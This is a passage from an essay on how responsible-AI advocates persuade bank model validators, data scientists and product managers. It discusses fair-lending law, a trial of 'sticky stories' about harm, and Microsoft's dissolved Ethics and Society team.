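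Some legal risk remains. Mondaq's legal briefing *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that using a stand-in for a protected characteristic can still count as intentional discrimination. The CFPB's rule also does not change state law or the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate-impact liability into state law, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

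Court rulings may loosen or tighten fair-lending rules. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that lenders want a federal court to strike down the state's rule because, they say, it pushes them towards race-conscious choices. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued on 29 October to overturn the CFPB's changes, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

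An advocate who still wants to use the law therefore has to name the specific law, product and state. The advocate also needs legal advice on the proposed fix. Setting a different approval threshold for each racial group would invite a claim of disparate treatment, whereas collecting better data or dropping an unreliable variable is much easier to defend.

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so deadlines in older presentations may be wrong. The high-risk class excludes systems that detect financial fraud, probably including the model that froze immigrants' accounts.

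The argument from model quality still applies to that model. Its training data contained few foreign transfers, its error rate on them is six times the rate on domestic payments, and nobody designed it to freeze accounts. A change of government doesn't alter these facts, but it can affect how much the bank has to care about them, and the April guidance shows regulators asking for less here too. An advocate is still better off with a finding that holds up without a legal argument, and can add one where it applies.

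Banks still have a reason to keep testing, since a bank that stops now may have to start again under a later administration. P13's financial company went beyond the law for a similar reason, while P4 thought future rules were too unpredictable to prepare for. Events since April 2025 give some support to both views.

### What people in finance report

There is very little evidence on how well this route works. Three of the sixteen practitioners in the study by Wang and colleagues worked in finance, all at companies with more than 50,000 employees. Their accounts mostly concern the business as a whole and only indirectly support going through model validation.

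Some of the evidence is encouraging. P9 said people trust a bank less once it has damaged its brand, and Wang and colleagues single out finance and healthcare as fields where companies care more about what customers think of their RAI work. P13 thought RAI was easier to build in because the company was not constantly trying to be "at the cutting edge". A validator's review takes time, so it probably has a better chance in a company that is used to moving slowly. P9's company could also afford to train existing staff in RAI, which would help validators who know statistics but have never tested a model for bias.

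P4 made a more ambitious argument, that a company with unfair practices is "leaving customers on the table". The lawyers suing the CFPB make a similar argument. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in $2 billion more a year if they gave Black customers access to financial products at the same rates as white customers. A validator couldn't use this industry-wide figure, quoted by one side in a lawsuit, to judge a particular model, but it might interest the executive who decides whether to pay for the fix.

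The evidence that profit comes first is at least as strong. None of the three was among the ten participants who ranked RAI below financial success, but P13 doubted that companies would care much about fairness before it cost them money. If P13 is right, a validation finding is effective when it describes a cost to the bank, while one that describes only harm to customers will get a low rating and a distant deadline.

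The interviews don't show how many fairness concerns in banks become formal findings, how many of those findings lead to a changed model, or how often a manager accepts the risk instead. Banks that track their findings could in principle work this out from their own records. The interviews also don't show whether presenting a concern as model risk works better than presenting the same concern as unfairness.

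### When the model works as intended

Validators ask whether a model is fit for its purpose, but they are much less likely to ask whether the purpose is a good one. A bank might build a model that predicts which customers will accept an expensive loan when they could get a cheaper one. The model could have excellent data and be equally accurate for every group, and the marketing team could use it exactly as its developers intended. A validator could test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the harm to customers comes from its intended use.

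Disparate-impact law could at least provide grounds to challenge a model like this if it sent more women or more black customers to the expensive loan, and the lender would then have had to justify the practice. Validation requires no such justification, so better testing doesn't make up for losing the legal argument. A thorough validation report might even help the lender by showing that the model is accurate and serves a business need.

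Testing is also limited in lending because a bank doesn't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a model wrongly rejects applicants from one group who would have repaid, comparing predictions with results will not reveal the error unless the bank lends to some of them anyway or finds out how they fared with another lender.

The severity rating can also work against the people with the most to lose. Under the current guidance, how closely a bank should watch a model depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's business relies on it. Portfolio size is one measure of that reliance. A small loan programme for people with no credit history might therefore count as immaterial to a large bank, even if it is the only legitimate place where some of them can borrow.

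The most serious problem may be that a validator can agree with the advocate and then accept a remedy that hurts the people the advocate wanted to protect. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that banks could deal with a model's uncertainty by adjusting it to produce "more severe or adverse" outputs and by limiting its use. This is a reasonable way for a bank to avoid losses, but if the finding is that a credit model is unreliable for recent immigrants, a cautious bank could respond by charging them more or refusing to lend to them, and the validator could then close the finding. An advocate who raises such a concern should propose a remedy with it, such as collecting better data on these applicants or having a person review their applications, and ask for the finding to stay open until someone has checked how many of them are getting loans.

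## Data scientists: a trial of stories about harm from their own systems

Validators are expected to look for weaknesses in a model, but the data scientists who build it may not be. Many data scientists are non-champions, meaning practitioners with no prior motivation or formal duty to work on responsible AI. Researchers know more about champions, who already care about the subject and are more likely to volunteer for studies of it.

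*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, which Nadia Nahar and six colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in September 2025, is mainly about the non-champions. The researchers watched data scientists avoid RAI work at one organisation, then tested whether a certain kind of story would make practitioners think harder about the harm their own systems could do. Few of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included such a controlled test.

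### Twenty-two hours at one organisation

Between April and November 2023, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI practices. They sat in on governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. They had expected to help by improving the organisation's templates and checklists.

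The governance team had already written detailed templates, coached people through them and answered their questions, but the data scientists still did as little as they could, so the templates were not the main problem. One of them, filling in a design template, completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another developer said she would use the RAI assessment only if she had to. One team filled in its templates only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. RAI came up once in the project meetings, in passing, and client deadlines always seemed more urgent.

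After several of these meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist directly what RAI concerns the project might raise. The data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. The best-known cases of AI bias involve race or gender, so people whose projects don't obviously involve either may conclude that RAI doesn't apply to them and overlook other risks, such as lost privacy or worse results for some other group. This is conjecture, but Duran and colleagues heard something similar from advocates, who said their coworkers often knew the general principles but couldn't see how to apply them to the product they were working on.

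If the conjecture is right, a list of other companies' scandals, which several practitioners recommended to Wang and colleagues, is less useful for persuading data scientists. The list may well alarm an executive who fears bad press, but a data scientist who builds demand-forecasting software could read it and feel reassured that the problems are all in hiring and policing.

The evidence comes from one organisation. The researchers were not allowed to record anything, and the data scientists may have discussed RAI when no researcher was there.

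### What makes a story sticky

Nahar and colleagues showed practitioners stories about harm from the practitioners' own systems. They took their approach from *Made to Stick*, a business book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. Their "sticky stories" are short accounts of harm that are concrete, severe, surprising, relevant and diverse.

One of their examples concerns software that schedules lift maintenance. The software keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because only one employee, David, uses it. The lift breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours. The story spreads online, and an investigation finds that the same software has neglected accessible lifts in dozens of buildings. The company faces millions in fines, settlements and repairs.

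The story is concrete because it has a named person in a particular lift, and severe because of what happens to him and to people in the other buildings. It is surprising because few people associate maintenance schedules with discrimination. It is relevant only to people who work on similar systems. Diversity applies to the whole set of stories, which should cover different kinds of harm and different people.

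OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the stories. A practitioner described a system, its purpose and a typical use. The researchers' program then combined several types of harm with people the system might affect, including some that developers tend to forget, such as film producers for a film recommender. GPT-4o wrote a first set of stories and then a second, using the first as examples of what to avoid. The program picked the more unusual ones, had the model add detail, and kept the two most severe. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write ordinary stories of about the same length from a single prompt.

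The researchers checked 240 stories about 15 kinds of application, with GPT-4o doing most of the rating. It rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones, and all of the sticky stories as concrete, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones. GPT-4o was grading its own writing, which is not ideal, but one of the researchers rated 30 stories separately and mostly agreed with it. The main exception was severity, where GPT-4o rated the ordinary stories too highly. Fewer of the sticky stories were rated relevant (89%, compared with 98%), because some were so dramatic that they were hard to relate to.

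### The trial

People who don't care about RAI are unlikely to sign up for a study of it, so the researchers advertised one about evaluating machine-learning systems in general. They received 291 responses, removed those that looked careless or fraudulent, and screened out people who expressed a strong interest in RAI. Thirty-one people took part, but a software fault reduced the final sample to 29.

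Each participant filled in two sections of an assessment modelled on Microsoft's, thinking aloud and using a project of their own. One section asked whether the system might distribute resources or opportunities unfairly, and the other whether it might stereotype, demean or erase people. The order was random. Everyone did their first section without stories. For their second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones. The averages were as follows.

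| | Ordinary group, no stories | Ordinary group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |
| Subcategories of harm | 1.38 | 0.54 new | 1.06 | 1.88 new |

The sticky group's time tripled, while the ordinary group's rose by 11%. The phrase "10 times more" time appears in the paper's introduction, but the sticky group spent twice as long as the ordinary group on the second task.

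Two stories total about 350 words and take a minute or two to read. The ordinary group spent only 48 seconds longer on its second task than on its first, so its members either skimmed the stories or spent less time thinking about harms. The researchers mostly saw skimming. One participant picked the most relevant story and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it". In the sticky group, people tended to work through the stories one at a time and consider whether each could really happen. One participant asked for three more stories and spent 31 minutes on the task.

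The averages for new categories fit groups of 16 and 13, which would mean that the sticky group found 22 new categories in total and the ordinary group found four. But the sticky stories described a wider range of harms, so some of those categories may have come straight from the stories. The researchers noticed outright copying only in the ordinary group, though. They also often saw people reject a story as unrealistic and then use it to think of a more likely problem in their own project, which is closer to what an advocate would want.

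The groups also differed at the start. The sticky group had spent less time on the first task and found fewer categories of harm. It included five of the six people who had left the first form blank, so it had more room to improve. Nahar and colleagues adjusted for these first results, experience and earlier interest in RAI. After the adjustment, chance alone would still produce differences in time and new categories as large as those they found less than once in a thousand such trials.

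Despite the screening, five of the 29 participants were champions, who thought hard about harm whichever stories they read. Only two participants rejected RAI outright, and both were in the sticky group, so the trial can't show how such people would have reacted to ordinary stories.

### How P17 came round

P17, one of those two, worked on code generation, where a model writes software. "I don't really believe in it, to be honest," P17 said of RAI, and cited racial bias in predicting which prisoners will reoffend as a cliché that had nothing to do with writing code. P17 spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms.

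P17 at first called one of the sticky stories "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". After thinking about programmers whose code isn't in English, P17 conceded, "Sure, you can overfit to English. This is actually true." A model overfits when it follows its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything different. By the end, P17 accepted that some of what had seemed "just tool issues" could count as RAI.

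This was a limited change. P17 already cared about whether a code generator works properly, and mainly changed their idea of what RAI covers. They showed no sign of a new concern for prisoners or anyone else outside their field. That may be enough for an advocate, because P17 could now see a reason to do some RAI work. P17 also understood the point in their own technical terms, much as a validator can act on unfairness once somebody describes it as a weakness in the model.

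Two months later, P17 reported running thorough safety checks on data before training and adding several layers of safety and legal filters. This report is encouraging, but nobody verified it.

### How far the result goes

The task without stories always came first, so practice, tiredness or ideas from that task could have affected the second. This makes it hard to say how much better sticky stories are than no stories. The order matters less for comparing the two kinds of story, because both groups did the tasks in the same sequence.

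A more serious limitation is that each person had only one session of about an hour, with a researcher listening. People probably try harder when someone is listening than when they fill in a form alone on the day before a launch. The conference version of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* warns that people would grow numb to extreme stories if they saw them regularly, and that companies that reward speed may not welcome a tool that lengthens assessments.

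The researchers emailed all 29 participants two months later to ask what they had done since. Nine replied, six from the sticky group and three from the ordinary group. Those in the sticky group described specific changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or setting stricter standards for labelling data. In the ordinary group, one person had changed nothing, another vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and a third had plans but had only passed on ideas to the company's RAI team. Nine replies are little more than anecdote, and people who have made a change have more reason to answer.

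The trial is therefore good evidence that sticky stories made people think longer and more widely that day, but it doesn't show that anyone's model became fairer.

### Surprise mattered more than money

Both groups read about their own systems, and GPT-4o rated the ordinary stories as slightly more relevant, so relevance can't explain why the sticky ones did better. It may still be necessary. The data scientists in the first part of the study had heard plenty about AI bias and dismissed it because it seemed to be about other people's work. Relevance may get data scientists to start reading without being enough to hold their attention.

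Surprise is a plausible explanation for the sticky stories' effect. Of the 17 participants who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 were in the sticky group. But the sticky stories were also more concrete and more severe, and the trial did not vary these qualities separately.

The stories were only partly about company losses. In the lift story, the fines come in the last sentence, after several about David. One participant, P23, responded to a story by recalling an earlier case that had cost a company millions of dollars. But the researchers never compared stories with and without such costs, so the trial provides very little evidence on whether the business case persuades data scientists.

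The participants' remarks suggest that many were bothered to have missed something about their own system. One said of a harm they hadn't known was possible, "But being a data scientist, that's not good." This sounds like professional pride, and an advocate can appeal to it by presenting RAI work as a way to find out what a model really does. This utility reframing doesn't need to mention revenue.

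Advocates can do something similar without software. Duran and colleagues interviewed one who drops the term RAI when it puts people off. This advocate asks the team to imagine that three particular things have happened a year from now, and to work out how the team could have reduced the risk. Another spends an afternoon writing a page for a specific team, because people sent to the company's general guidance just come back with questions.

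### Interest, effort and accuracy

Interviews with practitioners suggest that data scientists also care about whether their work is interesting. Seven of the sixteen people Wang and colleagues interviewed said their coworkers see RAI as grunt work. P5, the advocate at the manufacturer, knew engineers who cared more about what was technically interesting than about what customers had asked for. An advocate could therefore present a fairness problem as a technical puzzle, which it often is. Wang and colleagues wonder whether it is right to have to make fairness "fun" for developers. This approach could also misdirect effort, because the most interesting problem may not be the one that hurts the most people. For example, a data scientist might enjoy devising a new measure of fairness far more than relabelling a flawed dataset.

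It helps if the work is easy. P30, the other participant in the trial who had rejected RAI, came up with a simple text filter to remove harmful comments from the training data. P30 called it "pretty painless to deploy" and felt motivated to do it. P13, who worked in finance, similarly told Wang and colleagues that if a company already pays a team to clean its data, the same team can check whether the data is fair.

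Ease also affects which technical fix a company chooses. In-processing changes how a model learns, for instance by penalising it during training for treating groups differently. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model. P12, from the social media company, said post-processing is much easier to introduce widely because it doesn't require coordination with so many teams. But it may not address the cause of the problem, and the law restricts it in some fields.

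Some reluctance to do extra work is reasonable. P13 estimated that 80% of the models at their company were proofs of concept that never went into use, so most of the effort of fully assessing each one for fairness would be wasted. A sensible compromise might be a quick check at the start and a full assessment once the company decides to develop a model further.

Data scientists may also worry that a fairer model will be less accurate, and Deng and colleagues mention accuracy as one of the priorities that compete with RAI. This can happen because training usually aims for the fewest errors, and a rule about how to treat different groups can exclude the model that makes the fewest. But when poor data causes the gap between groups, better data can reduce both the gap and the errors.

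It isn't clear how common this worry is. One survey in the review found that practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. But people don't always act on such answers. Six participants in the trial said RAI was important but had shown little sign of it in their past work.

### One credit model, two arguments

Suppose a bank's credit model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. Applicants from group B are then three-quarters as likely to get a loan as those from group A (45 / 60 = 0.75).

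The data scientist might first answer that the model can't be unfair because it never uses group membership. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to make a model fair by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because other information in the data is related to sex.

A better answer would be that more people in group A might be able to repay. Suppose the bank can check this by buying reliable records of how the people it rejected repaid similar loans elsewhere. These are the results for 1,000 applicants from each group.

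| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 570 | 420 |
| Would repay, rejected | 80 | 160 |
| Would default, approved | 30 | 30 |
| Would default, rejected | 320 | 390 |

The model is right about 89% of group A and 81% of group B, or 85% overall. Most of the 160 people it wrongly rejects in group B have little or no credit history. An advocate could write this to the model validator:

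> The credit model's documentation reports 85% accuracy, but accuracy is 89% for group A and 81% for group B. Group B's approval rate is 75% of group A's. For every 1,000 applicants from group B, the model rejects 160 who would have repaid, twice as many as in group A. Most of those 160 have short credit histories, and the training data contained few people like them. More such people are applying, so overall accuracy will probably fall. Please open a finding. Until the developers correct the model, a loan officer should review every rejected applicant with a short credit history. The finding should stay open until an independent test shows similar error rates for both groups.

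The message to the data scientist who built the model could be quite different:

> The credit model rejected a nurse who has paid her rent on time for nine years and has never borrowed money. It scored her below a man who missed three card payments last year, because it treats an empty credit history much like a bad one. This mistake accounts for most of the 160 good customers it rejects in every 1,000 from group B. Can you find a way to tell an empty history from a bad one? Rent payments look promising, and the bank already has the account records, so you could add them to the existing training script and rerun the usual tests in about two days. If it works, accuracy should go up.

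Both messages use the same test results, but they differ in what comes first, what they ask for and what would count as success.

| | Model validator | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Main facts | A difference in accuracy that the documentation hides | A surprising mistake and its likely cause |
| Remedy | Human review now, then a correction and an independent test | A new input based on rent payments |
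| Measure of success | Similar error rates for both groups | Higher accuracy |

Nobody has tested these two messages. The second applies what the trial suggests about surprise and concrete detail. It also has both a number and a story, as some of Wang and colleagues' interviewees advised. The nurse should be a real applicant, with any identifying details removed. P17 and another participant, P26, objected to stories they found far-fetched, and a data scientist who looks for the nurse's application and can't find it will probably ignore the next message.

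If the rent data halves the number of good customers the model rejects in group B, from 160 to 80, the group's approval rate will rise to 53%. The ratio will rise to 0.88 and overall accuracy to 89%, which should please both colleagues.

But the data scientist might find an input that helps only group A, cutting the number of good customers rejected there from 80 to 20. Overall accuracy would rise to 88%, a success by the measure in the second message. Approvals would rise to 66% in group A but stay at 45% in group B, so the ratio would fall to 0.68. The advocate should therefore ask the data scientist to report errors for each group as well, even if this makes the message less appealing.

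The data scientist could also remove the gap in an afternoon through post-processing, by setting a lower passing score for group B. But if the groups are racial, that risks a disparate treatment claim in the United States.

Even the rent data wouldn't bring the ratio to 1, because in this example 65% of group A would repay and only 58% of group B. The bank might still decide to do more for group B, for instance by offering small loans that help people build a credit history. Neither message gives the bank a reason to do this, since both are about correcting the model's mistakes.

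## Product managers: fairness as product quality, and a launch at Microsoft

A data scientist who wants to spend two days making a credit model fairer usually needs a product manager to make room in the schedule. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed said product managers often held the power, so an advocate usually has to win them over to change anything.

Some product managers may not know that such advocates exist. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. The sample is tiny and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, but it suggests that some advocates have to introduce themselves before making their case.

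Most of the study's evidence about product managers comes from people who wanted something from them. The researchers approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

### Kate's offer of a better product

Kate, a PhD student who had done AI ethics work at several companies, picks up as much of a team's jargon as possible and very rarely says "fairness" or "ethics", which Kate considers loaded. Kate opens with "I'm here to help you make a better product", because "everyone can get behind making better products".

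Suppose a dictation app makes far more mistakes with some accents than with others. An advocate could call this unfair, or say that the app doesn't work properly for some of its users. The second description is just as true and, unlike P5's pitch about transparency and data, doesn't depend on a doubtful prediction. A product manager who agrees that the app should turn speech into text already accepts most of the argument.

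Like an appeal to user-centricity, the argument is weaker when the person harmed isn't a user. It is also little help when the product shouldn't exist. Several participants described an ethical problem that they thought the company should solve by not using AI for the feature. Someone who had offered to improve the feature would find it awkward to recommend this.

Kate doesn't describe a particular product that changed as a result. Ali and colleagues found that reframing a problem as a shared interest could work, but problems could just as easily go unaddressed, depending on personalities and office politics. Some team members became defensive, while others acknowledged the criticism but said they wouldn't act on it.

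### Launch dates and North Star metrics

Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said teams might tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers routinely launch with known faults and fix them later, so describing unfairness as a product fault gives them a familiar way to postpone dealing with it.

Gabriel, another ethics worker, thought teams would be much less annoyed by ethics advice if they got it at the start, when they could still change direction easily. Gabriel also wondered why teams asked for it so late. One likely reason is that their managers reward them for launching, and an early review could only give them more to do.

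Pushing harder can be risky for the advocate. Sam said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was dangerous because the company had no process for it. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, left an earlier employer partly because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch without any protection for himself.

Even when there is time, the work competes with whatever improves the team's North Star metric, the one measure (such as monthly users) a company or team uses to judge its success. Dave said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way".

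Imagine the dictation app has 10 million monthly users and 3% of them, or 300,000 people, have an accent it handles badly. Fixing this would keep one in ten of those people from leaving, which is 30,000 users, or 0.3% of the total. The same engineers could instead build a feature that should attract 100,000 new users, or 1%. A product manager could agree with everything the advocate says about the accents and still choose the new feature.

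Someone advised Dave early in his career that getting the CEO to make fairness or ethics part of a North Star metric "would have just changed everything". In the dictation app, for example, the company could require that no accent group's error rate be more than one and a half times the average. The fix would then no longer have to be justified by user numbers. Dave didn't say that he had seen a company do this.

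Some product teams also assumed that any fairness work would make their models less accurate or stop them from meeting revenue targets, so ethics workers spent time reassuring them in advance. Dave often heard the worry about accuracy, but he did not find that the suggestions made models worse in practice.

### The pass mark and the reorganisation

When one participant recommended fairness software to engineers, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The question is reasonable because engineers have targets for page load times and service failure rates. An advocate who has presented fairness as a kind of quality can hardly object when they ask for a fairness target too.

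But often neither the law nor the research provided a target number. If an advocate won't name one, the team can't tell when it has finished. If the advocate picks 80%, the team will probably stop at 81%, no matter who the remaining failures affect. The best target may be one based on the specific product, such as the error rate at which people give up on dictation and start typing. Several participants hoped that regulators would eventually set standards, though some worried that a single rule for every company could make things worse.

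Kate's method also takes time, because an advocate has to get to know a team before putting arguments in its terms. A reorganisation can waste that effort. James, the intern who had three bosses in three months, couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried and so risked repeating it. He thought the company rearranged its staff much as it ran A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users so that the company can keep the better one.

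### James and the cost of doing nothing

James's company made its money from engagement, meaning how much people used its platform. His team had to measure the merits of adding friction, which slows users down to make the platform more responsible. To justify this, the team needed evidence linking the platform to real-world harm that was strong enough to tell the company, "You will lose more money... if you don't throttle." James didn't see any evidence that strong while he was there.

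It is easy to see why if one writes the comparison down. Friction pays for itself when

Δp × L > C

where C is the yearly revenue the company loses through lower engagement, L is what a scandal would cost it, and Δp is how much the friction reduces the chance of a scandal in a given year.

Suppose the platform earns $2 billion a year and considers asking people to open an article before they share it. The company runs a two-week A/B test and finds that engagement falls by 0.5%. If revenue falls in proportion, C is $10 million. If a scandal would cost $200 million, the prompt saves money on average only if it reduces the yearly chance of a scandal by more than 5 percentage points (10 / 200), for instance from 10% to below 5%.

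Nobody could show that responsible AI work makes a scandal less likely. With a 10% chance of a scandal each year, the company would expect one in a decade, so it might wait many years before it saw any difference in its own record. An A/B test wouldn't help, because a scandal affects the whole company, not just one group of users. James compared the task to "predicting the future". Ali and colleagues add that the company's data systems did little to support this kind of work.

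The company had some reason to ask for evidence, because adding friction every time somebody imagined a scandal would make the platform unusable. But it could measure the drawbacks of friction in two weeks and might never be able to measure the benefits, so demanding firm proof favoured doing nothing. Ali and colleagues also point out that trying to measure something that may not be measurable leaves people less time for work that would probably help.

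Even perfect proof would have covered only the company's losses. If the platform contributed to violence but the company lost no money over it, L would be zero.

### A memo about artists

A team at Microsoft tried an argument of this sort shortly before a launch. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported this in March 2023 for Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Their sources were internal documents, a recording of a meeting, and current and former employees.

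The Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, was responsible for writing them. One former employee said people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how, and created rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

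In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn a written prompt into a picture. Testers had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost impossible to tell apart from the artist's own work.

According to Platformer, the team's main argument in the memo was about Microsoft's reputation. The team warned that artists would complain and the public would react badly, and it called the risk "real and significant enough to require redress before it damages Microsoft's brand". It also mentioned damage to the artists' own brands.

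Other passages were closer to an ethical argument. OpenAI had begun to give users full ownership of the images they made, which the team called "ethically suspect" when the system had reproduced someone else's work. The team also thought it likely that few artists had agreed to let companies use their work as training data. These points could easily have become legal ones, but the team doesn't predict a lawsuit against Microsoft in any of the passages Platformer quotes. Platformer itself brings up litigation, mentioning that the photo agency Getty Images sued a different company, Stability AI, in February 2023.

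Writing down a legal risk can create another one. Platformer notes that teams like this one may describe dangers that would cause trouble if they came out in a lawsuit, and P8 told Wang and colleagues much the same thing. That might be a reason to write about the brand instead, though nothing in the reporting shows that the team thought this way.

### What Microsoft changed

The team proposed several remedies, including stopping people from using living artists' names in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team. Microsoft's reply,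 as Platformer reports it, does not specify the modifications, so both accounts could be true.

A weaker version of the first proposal did appear. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quotes an early version of the tool's help page, on which Microsoft promised to let living artists report their names for "limiting the creation of images associated with their names". Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* for the tool still offered this in June 2026 and had added celebrities and organisations. The team had wanted to protect living artists automatically, but Microsoft's policy requires artists to know that the tool exists, find the form and apply. PC Gamer expected artists to be unhappy about this. It isn't known whether the policy came from the memo.

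Microsoft was willing to restrict the tool in other ways. At its wider launch on 21 March 2023, the filter was so strict that it flagged the word "Bing" (Neowin, 2023). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, admitted, "We seem to be overblocking quite a bit". If Microsoft could block prompts on this scale, it could probably have blocked a list of artists' names.

### The end of the team

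By the time of the wider launch, the Ethics and Society team no longer existed. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting in which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the reorganisation to the team. Montgomery said that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high", and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere.

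One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. The employee accepted that there were "business issues at play" but said the team had always been concerned about the company's negative effects on society, which the employee called significant. Montgomery refused because "the pressures remain the same", but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. Most of its members transferred to other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed on the team said they were too few to carry out their plans.

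On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was then laying off 10,000 people, so general cost-cutting may have contributed to the final decision. Cost-cutting is a weaker explanation for the October reorganisation, for which Montgomery gave a different reason at the time.

### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people working on its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In a longer statement, included in UC Today's *Microsoft Axed AI Ethics Team* (2023), the company said that growing investment had "sometimes meant adjusting team structures to be more effective".

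Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI, gave more detail on 1 May in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). Nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The company had put more money into the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service and had moved former Ethics and Society members into design and user research teams. Closing what was left of Ethics and Society affected seven people. Crampton argued that no single team could do this work for the whole company, and that Microsoft had learned from its work on privacy, security and accessibility to spread it across the business.

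A specialist who works inside a product team can raise a problem early, as Gabriel wanted, and doesn't have to start from nothing with every new project. But the specialist may report to the manager whose launch they want to delay. For much the same reason, bank regulators want the people who validate a model to be independent of the people who build it.

Employees complained that Microsoft had lost the people who turned its principles into product designs, and a total of 350 doesn't show whether anyone else was doing that job. Crampton described the closure as a choice about the most effective structure, whereas Montgomery had attributed the earlier cut to the need for speed. Both reasons may have mattered, but only Montgomery's is on record from the time of the first cut.

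### The organisation in 2026

Microsoft says it has since expanded its responsible AI work considerably. It says a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents from across the business supports the programme through quarterly oversight meetings. Below the council, leaders in each division put the policies into practice with help from champions in the product groups. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the company's internal standard. The company has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which might have reassured someone in Dave's position. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft reports training thousands of engineers and product managers on particular risks of AI agents.

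The biggest difference for an advocate is probably the review before release. In 2022 the Ethics and Society team had to persuade people with a memo, but a new image tool should now go through a review even if nobody writes one. The review can still approve a launch that harms people outside the company, and it isn't obvious that lost income for artists would meet Microsoft's criteria for a Sensitive Use, the category that gets extra scrutiny.

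Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott lead the council together, as they did in 2023. Scott was one of the two executives Montgomery had named as the source of the pressure to launch. Responsible AI concerns therefore reach someone who can delay a product but has strong reasons not to.

Microsoft writes in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that it and its customers have found that building trustworthy AI "is good for business". An advocate at Microsoft can quote this to a product manager, but a manager who agrees may still be under pressure to meet a launch date.

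### Would a better argument have worked?

The memo and the end of the team were separate matters, and Platformer does not report that one caused the other.

The memo's brand argument looks weak in some respects. The harm would fall on artists, most of whom were presumably not important customers. That harm would hurt Microsoft only if enough artists complained and enough of the public took their side. The passages Platformer quotes don't estimate the loss, while executives had large figures for the potential gains. At the relaunch of Bing in February 2023, a Microsoft finance executive told analysts that each percentage point of the search advertising market was a $2 billion revenue opportunity, CMSWire reported.

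If the team had estimated a one-in-four chance of $100 million in brand damage, the expected loss would have been $25 million, which Microsoft could make up by gaining an eightieth of a percentage point of that market. The comparison is rough, because the executive was talking about search and spoke after the team had written the memo. But it suggests that an estimate might not have helped, and a low one could even have made the risk easier to dismiss.

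Montgomery's refusal to reconsider is only limited evidence for the other explanation, that no argument could have outweighed the pressure to launch, because the reporting doesn't include anyone giving Montgomery a business reason to keep the team. The employee in that meeting granted that there were business reasons on the other side, then appealed to harm to society. The employee was also defending the team, not the remedies in the memo.

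Other companies were under similar pressure. In January 2023 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Meta employees were urging the company to approve AI products faster, and that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms. This rush followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but Microsoft had reorganised its Ethics and Society team the month before, so the pressure there began earlier.

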